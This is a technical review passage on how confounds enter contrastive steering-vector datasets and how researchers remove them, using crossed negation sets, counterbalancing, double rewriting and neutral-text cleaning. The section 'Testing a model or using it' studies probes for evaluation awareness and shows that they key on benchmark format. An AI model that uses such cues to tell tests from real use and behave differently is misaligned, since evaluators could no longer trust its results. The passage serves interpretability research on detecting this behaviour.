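A dataset can be large without varying the words it contrasts. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* builds its emotion pairs by putting 100 subjects in one template. Most of what the subject contributes cancels within each pair, leaving the difference between "happy" and "sad", which is the same in all 100 pairs. In the formula, $n$ is 100 but $b$ is as large as it would be with a single pair.

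The movie-review dataset of Tigges and colleagues varies the adjectives, so anything peculiar to one adjective averages out. But every adjective appears in the same sentence about a film, and anything peculiar to judging films or to adjectives as a class can remain.

The topic experiment by Xenos and colleagues is the clearest evidence that variety has an effect separate from size. The skewed dataset was as large as the natural one, but steering with it worked much worse.

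The difference between the two sides of a pair therefore needs to vary across the dataset. The table lists five ways to vary it and the confounds that each one leaves.

| What varies | Confounds that it makes pair-specific | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence frames | A particular next word, such as "great" after "This movie is" | The positive word in every positive sentence |
| Topics | Subjects that are commoner on one side | Subjects that people really do praise or criticise more often |
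| Parts of speech | Features of adjectives, when nouns and verbs also carry the sentiment | Differences found in all word classes |
| Languages | Spelling, English prefixes, numbers of tokens | Differences found in all the languages |
| Text generators | One model's favourite phrases and plots | Habits that the models share |

Some of the remaining confounds belong to the vocabulary itself, and a larger sample does not remove them. Suppose a researcher draws positive and negative words at random from an English dictionary. As the lists grow, the average difference in frequency between them approaches the difference in the language as a whole, which is not zero if Warriner and colleagues are right that positive words are more common. A short list might avoid this bias by luck, but that becomes less likely as the list grows. The same problem applies to dominance, which correlates with valence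 much more strongly than frequency does.

Translation helps only with differences that are specific to one language. The prefix in "unpleasant" has no direct counterpart in many languages, so mixing languages dilutes its effect. But Garcia and colleagues found that positive words were more frequent than negative ones in English, German and Spanish. To remove a difference that languages share, a researcher has to select texts so that sentiment and the suspected confound vary independently, as in a crossed dataset.

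### How many pairs a stable direction needs

*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of the averaging approach so far. It uses 1,036 pairs of opposites relevant to AI safety, including optimism and pessimism, comforting and tormenting, and honesty and deception. Two language models wrote about two million stories, 1,000 for each side of each pair, in five languages and ten genres, from diaries and fables to memos and news reports. For each pair of stories, a model produced a shared setup with a protagonist, then wrote both stories from it. Scherbakov and colleagues averaged the activations over each story, leaving out the first 50 tokens, and took the difference in means between the two sides of each pair of opposites.

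Each concept has a named opposite because a looser contrast can introduce sentiment as a confound. If a researcher compares calm with the average of many other emotions, most of them negative, the resulting vector largely tracks whether a feeling is positive or negative and captures little of the difference between calm and anxiety.

In three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, the vectors became good classifiers long before their directions stabilized. With 8 stories per side, they typically scored 0.81–0.93 at ranking unseen stories, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but two vectors from different sets of 8 stories had a cosine similarity of only 0.39–0.47. With 128 stories per side, the ranking score rose to 0.985–0.997 and the cosine similarity to 0.91–0.93.

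These figures allow a check of the formula. Under the same assumptions, two averages over separate sets of $n$ pairs should have a cosine of

$$A_n \approx \frac{s^2 + b^2}{s^2 + b^2 + \sigma^2/n}$$

The cosines at 8 stories imply that $\sigma^2$ is between 9 and 12.5 times as large as $s^2 + b^2$. At that ratio, the cosine at 128 stories should be between 0.91 and 0.93, which is what Scherbakov and colleagues measured. The pair-specific differences in their data evidently average out at the expected rate.

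Matching the stories reduces the number needed. The figures above come from drawing the stories for the two sides independently, so one side could have more German diaries than the other. When Scherbakov and colleagues kept each story together with its partner, vectors from separate sets of 250 pairs had a cosine of 0.988 to 0.990. By the same formula, $\sigma^2$ is then only about 3 times $s^2 + b^2$, so matched pairs would need roughly a quarter as many stories for the same stability.

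A probe can classify stories quite accurately after only a few examples, even though its direction is still rather poor. The formula implies that a vector from 8 stories has a cosine of 0.62 to 0.69 with the direction it would eventually reach, so it is about 50 degrees off. The error is spread over thousands of dimensions and has little effect on any particular story, while the correct component separates all of them. Accuracy is even less likely to reveal a shared confound, because unseen stories from the same generators also contain the confound, which helps the probe classify them.

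Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, studied how the number of samples affects steering. They used multiple-choice questions about political bias, power-seeking and other traits, with Llama 3 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Steering with 160 samples, a fifth of the training questions, worked almost exactly as well as steering with the full set. In tests with smaller samples, returns diminished at around 80 to 100 samples.

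The clearest benefit of averaging was less damage to the model's other abilities. Hao and colleagues measured this with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic and professional subjects. A vector from a single pair cut the larger model's score by 60 per cent relative to its unsteered score. The loss was 9 per cent with 5 pairs and 8.4 per cent with 89. The smaller model's score fell by 30.7 per cent with one pair and did not fall with five. They suggest that a larger sample averages out noise and unrelated features. This fits the pair-specific part of the formula. Once that part is small, adding pairs should make little difference, which is consistent with the early levelling-off.

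More pairs did not make the vectors work in new settings. Hao and colleagues wrote a more realistic set of 540 questions, some offering a choice between two courses of action and others open-ended. Steering had no obvious effect on these questions, even with vectors that had worked well on the original format. The vectors may have contained features of that format, or the realistic prompts may have produced activations on which adding the same vector has a different effect.

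*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis by Joschka Braun, covers 36 multiple-choice datasets about a chat assistant's behaviour and personality. Braun computed a vector from 500 pairs in each dataset and compared it with vectors from random subsets. For most of the datasets, the cosine similarity passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. These figures are slightly inflated because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the vector they were compared with.

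About a hundred pairs therefore give a fairly stable vector in this kind of data. However, all of these convergence figures compare one estimate with another, so they measure how well researchers know the average of their dataset, not how much of that average comes from confounds.

### Agreement between pairs

Researchers can also check whether individual pairs' activation differences point the same way. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) did this in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* for the same 36 datasets, using the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They took the cosine between each pair's difference and the average difference, and compared it with how well the average steered the model.

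In the six datasets that steered best, the differences within pairs pointed in similar directions. In the six that steered worst, the directions were scattered, and some were at right angles to the average. When the differences were more closely aligned, steering tended to have a larger effect and push the answer the wrong way less often. It pushed the answer the wrong way in about a third of all test samples, and in between 3 and 50 per cent of samples in individual datasets. Braun and colleagues conclude that steering is unreliable when a behaviour has no coherent direction in the model.

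High agreement does not show that the direction isolates sentiment, because the shared confound contributes to $A_n$ in the same way as sentiment, through the sum $s^2 + b^2$. If $b$ grows, the agreement rises. The next table keeps $s = 2$ and $\sigma = 6$ and increases only the confound.

| Shared confound $b$ | One pair with the long-run average | Two averages of 100 pairs each | Average of 100 pairs with true sentiment |
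|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.44 |

Across these four datasets, the pairs agree better and the average becomes more reproducible as the direction gets worse. Someone choosing a dataset by agreement would pick the last one, in which the confound is twice as long as the sentiment part.

Something like this happened when Braun changed the prompts. One version began each positive prompt with an instruction that encouraged the behaviour and each negative prompt with one that discouraged it, which added much the same difference to every pair. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that agreement exceeded 0.95 for most datasets with only ten of these pairs, whereas the plain prompts took up to 100 pairs to pass 0.9 for most datasets. The resulting vectors did not steer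 much better, as they should have if agreement measured the quality of the direction, and none of the seven types of prompt clearly outperformed the others.

Braun and colleagues found that vectors from the same questions but different prompt types had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, although resampling 200 to 500 pairs of any one type gave vectors with similarities above 0.99. A researcher could therefore compute two nearly perpendicular directions for the same behaviour, each almost perfectly reproducible. The directions differ partly because of token position, since some prompts include the answer and others stop just before it. Still, at least one of the two directions must consist largely of something other than the behaviour.

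The length of the average difference is no better a guide, because a long difference vector can come from a strong feature, a strong confound, or large activations. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between this length and steering performance across 50 behaviours. Braun and colleagues found that behaviours steer better when the positive and negative activations are well separated, but they measured that separation relative to the scatter within each group, so the two results are compatible.

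Scherbakov and colleagues compared how often each word occurs in the stories on the two sides of each concept pair in the story dataset. The more the word frequencies differed, the faster vectors from different samples converged, with a rank correlation of 0.59 to 0.65. This statistic also separated the 52 fastest pairs from the 52 slowest almost perfectly. Truthfulness and lying were among the slowest 5 per cent of pairs in every model, as were loyalty and betrayal, presumably because a story about a lie uses much the same words as a story about an honest answer.

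A direction may converge quickly because it reflects a strong concept, since concepts that differ more in meaning need more different words. It may also converge quickly because it largely encodes vocabulary. The stories seldom name their concept, which rules out the possibility that the direction merely encodes the concept's name, but a story can avoid the word "cruelty" and still be full of verbs for cruel acts. Positive and negative texts use different vocabularies, so fast convergence is expected for sentiment under either explanation.

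### Text generators as a source of confounds

Most large contrastive datasets now come from language models, which can write thousands of matched pairs for a few dollars. The stories of Scherbakov and colleagues cost about \$500. When one model writes all the pairs, its habits appear throughout the dataset. It may place cheerful characters in gardens and unhappy ones in the rain, or write the positive text in slightly smoother prose. A habit that varies with sentiment becomes a confound shared across the pairs.

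*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) illustrates the problem in image generation. It uses a language model to write pairs of prompts for an attribute such as age, in order to keep other content fixed and avoid biased selection by hand. But if most of the old people in the prompts are men, steering along the age direction also changes gender. The paper therefore asks the language model for balanced pairs, but this corrects only the imbalances that someone has thought to mention.

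Scherbakov and colleagues measured how much the choice of generator matters. They left out one language, one genre or one generator, computed a vector from the remaining stories, and compared it with a vector from the omitted ones. The table gives the range of results across three models.

| Group left out | Ranking score on its stories | Cosine between the two vectors |
|---|---|---|
| One of five languages | 0.997–0.999 | 0.95–0.96 |
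| One of ten genres | 0.999–1.000 | 0.91–0.92 |
| One of two generators | 0.993–0.998 | 0.87 |

The generator made the largest difference to the direction but hardly any to the classification. Sampling noise cannot explain the difference in direction. Each generator had written 500 stories per side, and when Scherbakov and colleagues split the stories into halves of 500 without regard to generator, the two vectors had a cosine of at least 0.994. The drop to 0.87 between generators means that each generator has a systematic effect on the vector. The genre figure is less clear-cut because the vector for a single genre comes from only 100 stories per side.

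To roughly estimate the size of the effect, suppose that both vectors contain the same common part, and that each generator adds its own part, equally long and orthogonal to the common part and to the other generators' parts. If the cosine between the two vectors is 0.87, each has a cosine of 0.93 with the common part. Mixing two generators raises this to 0.96, and mixing fourteen would raise it to 0.99.

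The common part includes every habit that the generators share, so it may not be the concept. Language models share many habits because they learned from overlapping text and often from one another's output. Henry's dataset, which used 14 generators, has this problem. With 250 pairs per concept, directions from two halves of the data agreed at about 0.97 in seven of the eight models in which Henry checked, and Henry cites a companion study in which leaving out any one generator did not change the results. Neither check can detect a bias that all 14 generators share. Henry concedes that the dataset could reflect how language models write about a contrast, and suggests testing this by repeating the extraction with pairs written by people, but did not run that test.

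The format of a text can also shift a direction. Scherbakov and colleagues gave the models the same stories in five formats, including plain text, a user's message and an assistant's reply. The vectors stayed close, with average cosines of 0.92 to 0.97 in the Qwen model. But the small shifts were systematic. Across all 1,036 concepts, ten directions accounted for more than 70 per cent of the shift between two formats, compared with less than half a per cent if the shifts had been random. They attribute this to register, the style suited to a situation. Emotional and moral contrasts, such as comforting and tormenting, moved least, which is reassuring for sentiment.

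Results on real text also support using varied synthetic data. Scherbakov and colleagues searched 128,000 chat exchanges and 128,000 web passages for texts that scored high on each vector. For every concept, in each model family, they found at least one example that another language model judged convincing. So the vectors respond to more than features of machine-written stories. But as Scherbakov and colleagues note, a high score can also come from a neighbouring or correlated direction. For example, a happy passage would pass this test even if it scored high only because of its happy words.

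### Edited film reviews

Text classifiers had the same problem before anyone steered a language model. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) found that sentiment classifiers for film reviews relied on words that merely correlate with sentiment. The classifiers treated "horror" as a sign of a negative review and "romantic" as a sign of a positive one. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked crowd workers to reverse each review's sentiment while changing as little else as possible. For example, a negative review of a horror film became a positive review of the same horror film.

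Classifiers trained only on the original reviews did much worse on the rewritten ones. Training on both versions largely fixed this, because the genre no longer predicted the label. Contrastive pairs rely on the same reasoning, but the rewritten reviews have the advantage that people chose a different edit for each one instead of filling in a template.

A later paper, *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2022), found limits to this benefit in two other tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another and answering questions about a passage. Joshi and He sorted the edits by type, such as adding a negation, changing a quantity or replacing a word, and found that training on one type did not reliably help with the others. Training on edited examples makes the classifier rely on the features that the editor changed, and it can lead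 the classifier to neglect equally good features that the editor left alone. In some cases the edited data strengthened a misleading correlation. Joshi and He identify the limited variety of the edits as the main obstacle.

Their result applies to sentiment directions. Reviewers can express a low opinion with an adjective, a negation, sarcasm or a plain account of walking out halfway through. If most editors reverse a review's sentiment by replacing its adjectives, the pairs differ mainly in adjectives, however many films they cover. The reviews that Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton collected would suit the test with human-written pairs that Henry describes, but a researcher would first have to count how often the editors made each kind of change.

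## Separating sentiment from a known confound

A researcher who suspects a confound that more data will not remove can, before extracting the direction, choose texts in which sentiment and the confound vary independently, so that the confound cancels. Alternatively, the researcher can extract the direction first, then estimate the confound's contribution and remove it. This second method works with existing texts, but it can also remove some of the sentiment.

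### "Good", "bad" and "not"

In a dataset built by word substitution, the sentiment of a sentence varies with the sentiment of one word. Negation can separate the two. For example, "good" and "not bad" are positive descriptions of a meal, while "bad" and "not good" are negative. We can score each of these four texts for three properties.

| Text | Word sentiment | Presence of "not" | Sentence sentiment |
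|---|---|---|---|
| good | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| not bad | −1 | 1 | +1 |
| bad | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| not good | +1 | 1 | −1 |
| Average of the positive texts | 0 | 0.5 | +1 |
| Average of the negative texts | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Difference in means | 0 | 0 | 2 |

This is a crossed dataset, because each kind of sentence sentiment occurs with each kind of word. If the model's activation is a sum of vectors for the three properties, the difference in means keeps only sentence sentiment. The researcher does not need to know how the model represents "not" or "bad". Each adjective appears once on each side. Unlike matching word lists on one property at a time, this also cancels anything the adjective contributes regardless of context, including its spelling, frequency, arousal and dominance.

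The cancellation depends on equal numbers. Suppose that a share $p$ of the texts on each side has no "not". The average word sentiment is then $2p - 1$ on the positive side and the opposite on the negative side, which leaves a difference of

$$2(2p - 1)$$

This is zero when $p = 0.5$. If 90 per cent of the texts are plain statements, it is 1.6, compared with 2 for sentence sentiment, so adding a few negated sentences to a large collection of ordinary ones does little to separate sentiment from the confound.

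A linear probe gains something different from the four cells. Let $x$ be a text's word sentiment and $y$ the presence of "not", and suppose the probe has only these two properties to work with. It computes $k_1 x + k_2 y + k_3$ and calls the text positive if the result is above zero. To classify "good" and "not bad" correctly, it needs

$$k_1 + k_3 > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad -k_1 + k_2 + k_3 > 0$$

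Adding the two gives $k_2 + 2k_3 > 0$. For "bad" and "not good", it needs

$$-k_1 + k_3 < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad k_1 + k_2 + k_3 < 0$$

and adding these gives $k_2 + 2k_3 < 0$. Both cannot be true, so no choice of weights sorts all four texts. The best such a probe can do is three out of four. To do better, it needs activations in which the model has already combined the adjective with the "not", which is what computing sentence sentiment amounts to.

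This argument needs more than four texts. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, a probe can separate almost any four points however the researcher labels them, so perfect accuracy on these phrases alone would not be evidence that the probe detects sentiment. The researcher has to train the probe on many adjectives and test it on others, for instance training on "good", "bad", "pleasant" and "unpleasant" and testing on "useful" and "useless". The activations also have to come from the adjective or a later token, because at the word "not" the model has not yet processed the adjective.

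The scores in the table are also oversimplified, because "not bad" is weaker praise than "good". If "not bad" scores 0.4 instead of 1, and "not good" scores −0.8 instead of −1, the difference in sentence sentiment falls from 2 to 1.6, while word sentiment and "not" still cancel. But the positive texts now have an average strength of 0.7 and the negative ones 0.9, so the direction includes a little emotional charge. Researchers can correct this by collecting ratings of whole phrases instead of single words, and choosing phrases with equal average strength for the two sides.

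Crossing removes only confounds that vary separately from the sentence's sentiment. A model probably predicts praise after "not bad" as it does after "good", so the direction still includes a tendency towards praising words. Each additional yes-or-no confound doubles the number of cells. Adding formality brings the total to eight, and crossing ten such confounds with sentiment takes 2,048. A difference in means doesn't require every combination, as long as each confound has the same average in the positive and negative sentences.

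### Testing a model or using it

The clearest measurement of how much a crossed dataset helps comes from work on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell whether someone is testing it or using it for ordinary work. Researchers had trained probes to tell benchmark questions from users' requests, but benchmark questions usually have a rigid format, such as four lettered options, while users write freely. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) therefore crossed the purpose of a prompt with its format.

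The formatted test questions came from standard benchmarks in general knowledge, science and arithmetic. For ordinary use, Devbunova took the opening messages of real chats in the ShareGPT collection and had a language model rewrite suitable ones as benchmark questions, without adding answers. The remaining prompts, casual ones from a test, were the first lines of dialogues in MuTual, a dataset for testing conversational reasoning.

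Length could also have distinguished the two kinds of prompt, since the median was 248 characters for the benchmark questions and 113 for the chat messages. Devbunova sorted the questions into 30 length bands and drew as many chat messages as questions from each band, which left 1,076 prompts of each kind. The probes were logistic regressions on the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at the last token of each prompt. The table gives the share of prompts that the probes classified as tests at one layer.

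| Prompts | Actual purpose | Ordinary training | Crossed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual dialogue lines | Test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chat messages | Use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat messages in benchmark format | Use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The ordinary probe was trained only on benchmark questions and unaltered chat messages. It classified prompts of those two kinds almost perfectly, so a researcher could not have detected a problem from its accuracy on them. Yet it classified 94.5 per cent of the reformatted chat messages as tests and missed every casual test prompt. A probe of the same type trained on all four kinds of prompt misclassified 7.2 per cent of the reformatted messages. Results at other layers were similar.

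Devbunova also rewrote the chat messages in a formal academic tone without changing their structure. The ordinary probe classified almost none of them as tests, so it was responding to the template and not to the style of the language. The reformatting had also left some answers in the prompts, such as filled-in "Answer:" fields. Removing these raised the share of multiple-choice rewrites that the ordinary probe classified as tests from 55 to 70 per cent to 94 to 95 per cent, so the stray answers had been hiding part of the format effect.

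The evidence that crossed training works is weaker than the evidence that ordinary training fails. Devbunova tested the crossed probe on a held-out fifth of the same pooled data, so a probe that recognised the sources would also have done well. The opening line of a MuTual dialogue is a doubtful example of a test, since a single remark need not suggest that anyone is testing the model, and Devbunova treats it as an approximation. These lines are also shorter than the chat messages, because Devbunova matched lengths only between the original two groups. The probe could have learned to detect short MuTual lines and benchmark subject matter instead of tests in general. The study also covers only one model.

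For sentiment, the word is a confound in the same way as the format. A probe trained on "good" and "bad" could classify every plain sentence correctly and still label "not bad" as negative. Testing existing sentiment probes on negated sentences would show whether they make this error.

### Counterbalancing the answers

Researchers often counterbalance the answers in multiple-choice datasets, making "(A)" the desired answer about as often as "(B)", as in the corrigibility questions of Mayne and colleagues. Random assignment leaves a little of the letter difference, but making each letter the desired answer in exactly half of the questions removes it completely, if the letter contributes the same vector each time. Using every question twice, with the options in both orders, would also balance the letters within each question.

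Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that this is not enough to make steering independent of the letter. They randomised the letters in 40 datasets about a model's opinions and behaviour, along with "Yes" and "No" where those were the answers. They steered two chat models, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Qwen 1.5 with 14 billion. For each question, they measured the gap between the model's scores for the desired and undesired answers at seven steering strengths and fitted a straight line to the results. A steep upward slope means steering works well, and a negative slope means it shifts the model towards the undesired answer.

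Although the data were balanced, the slope often depended on the format of the desired answer. Steering towards "Yes" tended to work better than steering towards "No". Neither letter worked better overall, but there were strong differences within individual datasets. Steering worked better towards "(B)" in a dataset about corrigibility and towards "(A)" in one about self-awareness. In many of the datasets with wide variation, steering pushed the model the wrong way on almost half the questions. The answer format explained a large part of the variation in some of these datasets.

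Counterbalancing makes the average letter difference in the training pairs close to zero, but the model can still respond to the vector differently depending on the answer options. Tan and colleagues conclude that simple debiasing of the dataset cannot fix this. Sentiment researchers should expect the same limit. A direction from a perfectly crossed set of phrases might still change "good" more easily than "not bad", so they should report steering results separately for each cell.

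### Rewriting a text twice

Crossing and counterbalancing both require the researcher to name the confound in advance. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to remove some confounds that nobody has named. It measures how strongly reward models, which score responses to help train language models, respond to properties such as sentiment and length. A researcher can have a language model reverse the sentiment of a review and then compare the scores of the two versions, but the rewriter can also make other changes. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrected spelling mistakes, even when instructed to change nothing else. Comparing a misspelt original with its rewrite therefore mixes the effect of sentiment with the effect of spelling.

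Their solution is to rewrite the text a second time, back to its original sentiment, and to compare the two rewrites with each other. The same arithmetic should apply to activations. Let a positive original contain sentiment $s$ and the writer's own habits $o$, and let every rewrite contain the rewriter's habits $r$. The original minus its negative rewrite is

$$(s + o) - (-s + r) = 2s + (o - r)$$

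The second rewrite minus the first is

$$(s + r) - (-s + r) = 2s$$

Reber and colleagues tested the idea on film reviews, using a property that should not matter: whether the review begins with a vowel. They added spelling mistakes only to the reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. Its first rewrite, which began with a consonant, scored −5.6, and so did the second, which began with a vowel again. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an initial vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly suggests that it has no effect. Over the whole dataset, the error of the single-rewrite method grew as they added more spelling mistakes, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

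In another test, they replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, whose output should hardly depend on length. They made long reviews increasingly likely to be positive, keeping the number of reviews at 9,374. Comparing long reviews with short ones produced a large false effect of length. The estimate from a single rewrite stayed near zero but drifted as the correlation between length and sentiment grew, while the estimate from a double rewrite did not drift. On real reward models, the direct comparison gave a larger effect of length and a smaller effect of sentiment than the double rewrite did. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about \$60.

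Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must add to the score without interacting with the property of interest. Corrected spelling probably meets the first assumption, but putting cheerful characters in gardens and unhappy ones in the rain violates it, as does the choice of sentiment words. In one of their examples, a reviewer gives a film "a 2 instead of a 1" and calls it the worst movie. GPT-4o changed "worst" to "best" and left the rating unchanged. A second rewrite could turn "best" back into "worst", but "best" would still appear only on the positive side of the comparison.

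Another of their rewrites happens to put a strongly negative word in a positive review. The original calls a film ridiculous and dismisses anyone who thinks the acting great, while the rewrite calls the film amazing and dismisses anyone who thinks the acting terrible. A researcher could ask for more rewrites like this one and combine double rewriting, which would remove the rewriter's general habits, with a crossed dataset, which would remove word sentiment as a confound.

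### Cleaning the emotion vectors of Claude

Removing confounds after extraction became common practice with a study from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for a separate vector for each of 171 emotions, from "happy" to "desperate", in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the dataset, the model itself wrote short stories in which a character experiences a given emotion. It wrote 12 for each emotion on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 in all.

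For each story, the researchers averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then averaged over all the stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean over all 171 emotions. Because every emotion occurs equally often with every topic, the subtraction removes whatever a topic contributes regardless of emotion. It also removes what short stories in general have in common.

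Hollowell (2026) notes in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* that the word list leans towards negative emotions. The mean over emotions is therefore probably somewhat negative rather than neutral, and subtracting it would shift all 171 vectors slightly towards the positive.

Sofroniew and colleagues found that properties unrelated to emotion could still influence readings along these vectors. To reduce this, they ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts and computed the principal components of the activations. The first principal component is the direction along which the activations vary most, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. They kept enough of the leading components to account for 50 per cent of the variance and removed them from every emotion vector. For an emotion vector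 $v$ and a single component $u$ of length 1, the cleaned vector is

$$\tilde v = v - (v \cdot u)\,u$$

When there are several components, the procedure subtracts one such term for each. The reasoning is that variation in neutral text cannot come from emotion, so a direction along which neutral text varies a lot is likely to carry something else.

An invented example shows when this works. Let the neutral component be $u = (0, 1)$, and let a confound add $(0, 2)$ to the vector. If the true sentiment vector is $(5, 0)$, the measured vector is $(5, 2)$, which has a cosine of 0.93 with true sentiment. Cleaning recovers the true vector, $(5, 0)$. But if the true sentiment vector is $(4, 3)$, the measured vector is $(4, 5)$, with a cosine of 0.97, and cleaning gives $(4, 0)$, which lowers the cosine to 0.80. Cleaning removes the confound in both cases, but in the second it also removes the part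 of the sentiment vector that lies along $u$.

Cleaning with neutral text also misses any confound that appears only in emotional text. Neutral transcripts vary in sentence length and word frequency, so they can reveal directions for these. But they contain no weeping or slammed doors, so if stories about sadness are full of crying, the vocabulary of crying stays in the vector for sadness.

Sofroniew and colleagues report that the procedure smoothed some of the fluctuation between neighbouring tokens, but that their findings held qualitatively with the uncleaned vectors. The vectors activated most strongly on the parts of the training stories that concern the emotion. The researchers take this as evidence that the vectors mainly represent the emotion itself, though they say some confounds from the dataset probably remain.

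Hollowell repeated the extraction on Gemma 2, a 27-billion-parameter model not trained as an assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 again wrote 205,200 stories, along with 500 neutral dialogues for the cleaning. Hollowell read 300 of the stories and judged that 298 clearly depicted the intended emotion, and none used the emotion's name. Cleaning removed 18 per cent of the variance in the vectors and raised the correlation between their main axis and people's ratings of pleasantness from 0.681 to 0.720. The gain is small, and with 45 emotion words, the uncertainty in the cleaned figure runs from 0.54 to 0.85.

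Hollowell also computed emotion vectors from the input token embeddings, before any layer had processed them. These vectors depend only on which tokens the stories contain, not on their order or context. Their main axis correlated with pleasantness at 0.378 without cleaning and 0.479 with it. So a good deal of the emotional structure comes from vocabulary alone, and cleaning made that structure clearer instead of removing it. This is not a fault in the procedure, since neutral text cannot be used to identify which words belong to joy or fear, but a cleaned emotion vector may still reflect word choice.

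Other researchers have used the procedure with much less data. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) uses nine stories per emotion and 40 neutral stories in two small models. It averages the activations over each neutral story. Because 40 averages can yield at most 39 components, the cleaning can remove only what varies among those stories.

### Raw and cleaned directions in Qwen2.5

In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026) compared directions with and without cleaning in two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. They used 12,810 neutral texts and 7,417 texts that people had labelled with one of eight emotions, four positive (joy, love, excitement and gratitude) and four negative (sadness, anger, fear and disgust). They computed a direction for each emotion by subtracting the average of the other seven from its mean activation, then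 cleaned it by removing the leading neutral components, up to 50 per cent of the variance. To get a direction for valence, they subtracted the average of the negative directions from the average of the positive ones.

They compared this valence direction with a sentiment direction, the difference in means between texts labelled positive and negative. They also steered with it and measured the change in the model's preference for answering "positive" over "negative". Separately, they projected each text onto the eight emotion directions and trained a probe to predict sentiment from the scores.

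| Measure | 0.5B, raw | 0.5B, cleaned | 3B, raw | 3B, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking score for recognising emotions | 0.616 | 0.883 | 0.611 | 0.891 |
| Cosine with the sentiment direction, tweets | 0.076 | 0.717 | 0.166 | 0.664 |
| Cosine with the sentiment direction, film reviews | 0.041 | 0.599 | 0.232 | 0.551 |
| Steering effect of valence, tweets | 0.112 | 0.393 | 0.276 | 1.214 |
| Accuracy of the sentiment probe, tweets | 88.66% | 87.99% | 90.70% | 90.09% |
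| Accuracy of the sentiment probe, film reviews | 81.88% | 81.77% | 79.13% | 78.21% |

Cleaning changed the individual directions substantially. The raw valence direction was almost orthogonal to the sentiment direction in the smaller model, and steering with it had less effect than steering with the strongest of 50 random directions. After cleaning, it steered the model on tweets nearly as well as the sentiment direction, which scored 0.398 in the smaller model and 1.305 in the larger one. However, the sentiment probes did slightly worse with cleaned scores in every case.

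The neutral text likely explains this. At the layers that Khan and colleagues chose, one component accounted for 99.74 per cent of the neutral variance in the smaller model and 99.12 per cent in the larger one. The 50 per cent rule therefore removed a single direction, as would any threshold from 30 to 70 per cent. The activations vary so much along this direction that even a small component of it in an emotion vector can affect the score more than the emotion does. A probe that uses eight scores can correct for this without cleaning, because each score contains some multiple of the same nuisance and the scores can be weighted so that these multiples add up to zero. Cleaning makes sentiment readable from individual directions, but it does not add missing information.

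A further measurement supports this reading. Khan and colleagues calculated how much of the sentiment direction lies in the space spanned by the eight emotion directions. For film reviews in the smaller model, the share was 49.54 per cent before cleaning and 50.22 per cent after it. The direction already contained sentiment before cleaning, mixed with something much larger. They warn that cleaning may also remove sentiment. The losses in probe accuracy are consistent with that but too small to settle the question.

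The improvement does not show that the cleaned direction is free of word sentiment. The sentiment direction used for comparison comes from ordinary labelled texts, in which positive statements mostly contain positive words, so the two directions can agree either because both track sentence sentiment or because both track vocabulary. Cleaning removed a large nuisance from these models' activations, but it was a general feature of the activations rather than a difference between positive and negative language.

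### Filtering with a sparse autoencoder

A more selective kind of cleaning first breaks the activation into parts. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild an activation from a few of a large number of components, called latents, many of which respond to a recognisable feature of the text. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, use it to pick out the latents that best separate positive from negative texts. Each latent gets the score

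$$\frac{\lvert \bar a_p - \bar a_n \rvert}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_n^2}$$

where $\bar a_p$ and $\bar a_n$ are its average values on the positive and negative texts and $\sigma_p^2$ and $\sigma_n^2$ are its variances. They multiply the highest-scoring latents by a factor of 10 to 100, rebuild the activations, and then compute a difference in means or train a probe as usual.

Zhao and colleagues tested six concepts on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, using 50 prompts for each, and counted how many more outputs went the intended way with steering than without it. For Amazon reviews, filtering raised the gain with the difference in means from 38 to 44 percentage points. For sentiment in tweets, steering with the unfiltered vectors was slightly worse than not steering, at −2 points. Filtering brought the difference in means to 2 points and the probe to 8. Each output is worth 2 points, so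 the difference in means improved by only two outputs on tweets. Some of the gain from filtering may come from having more versions to choose from, because Zhao and colleagues also tried seven numbers of latents and five multiplying factors, settings that the plain methods do not have.

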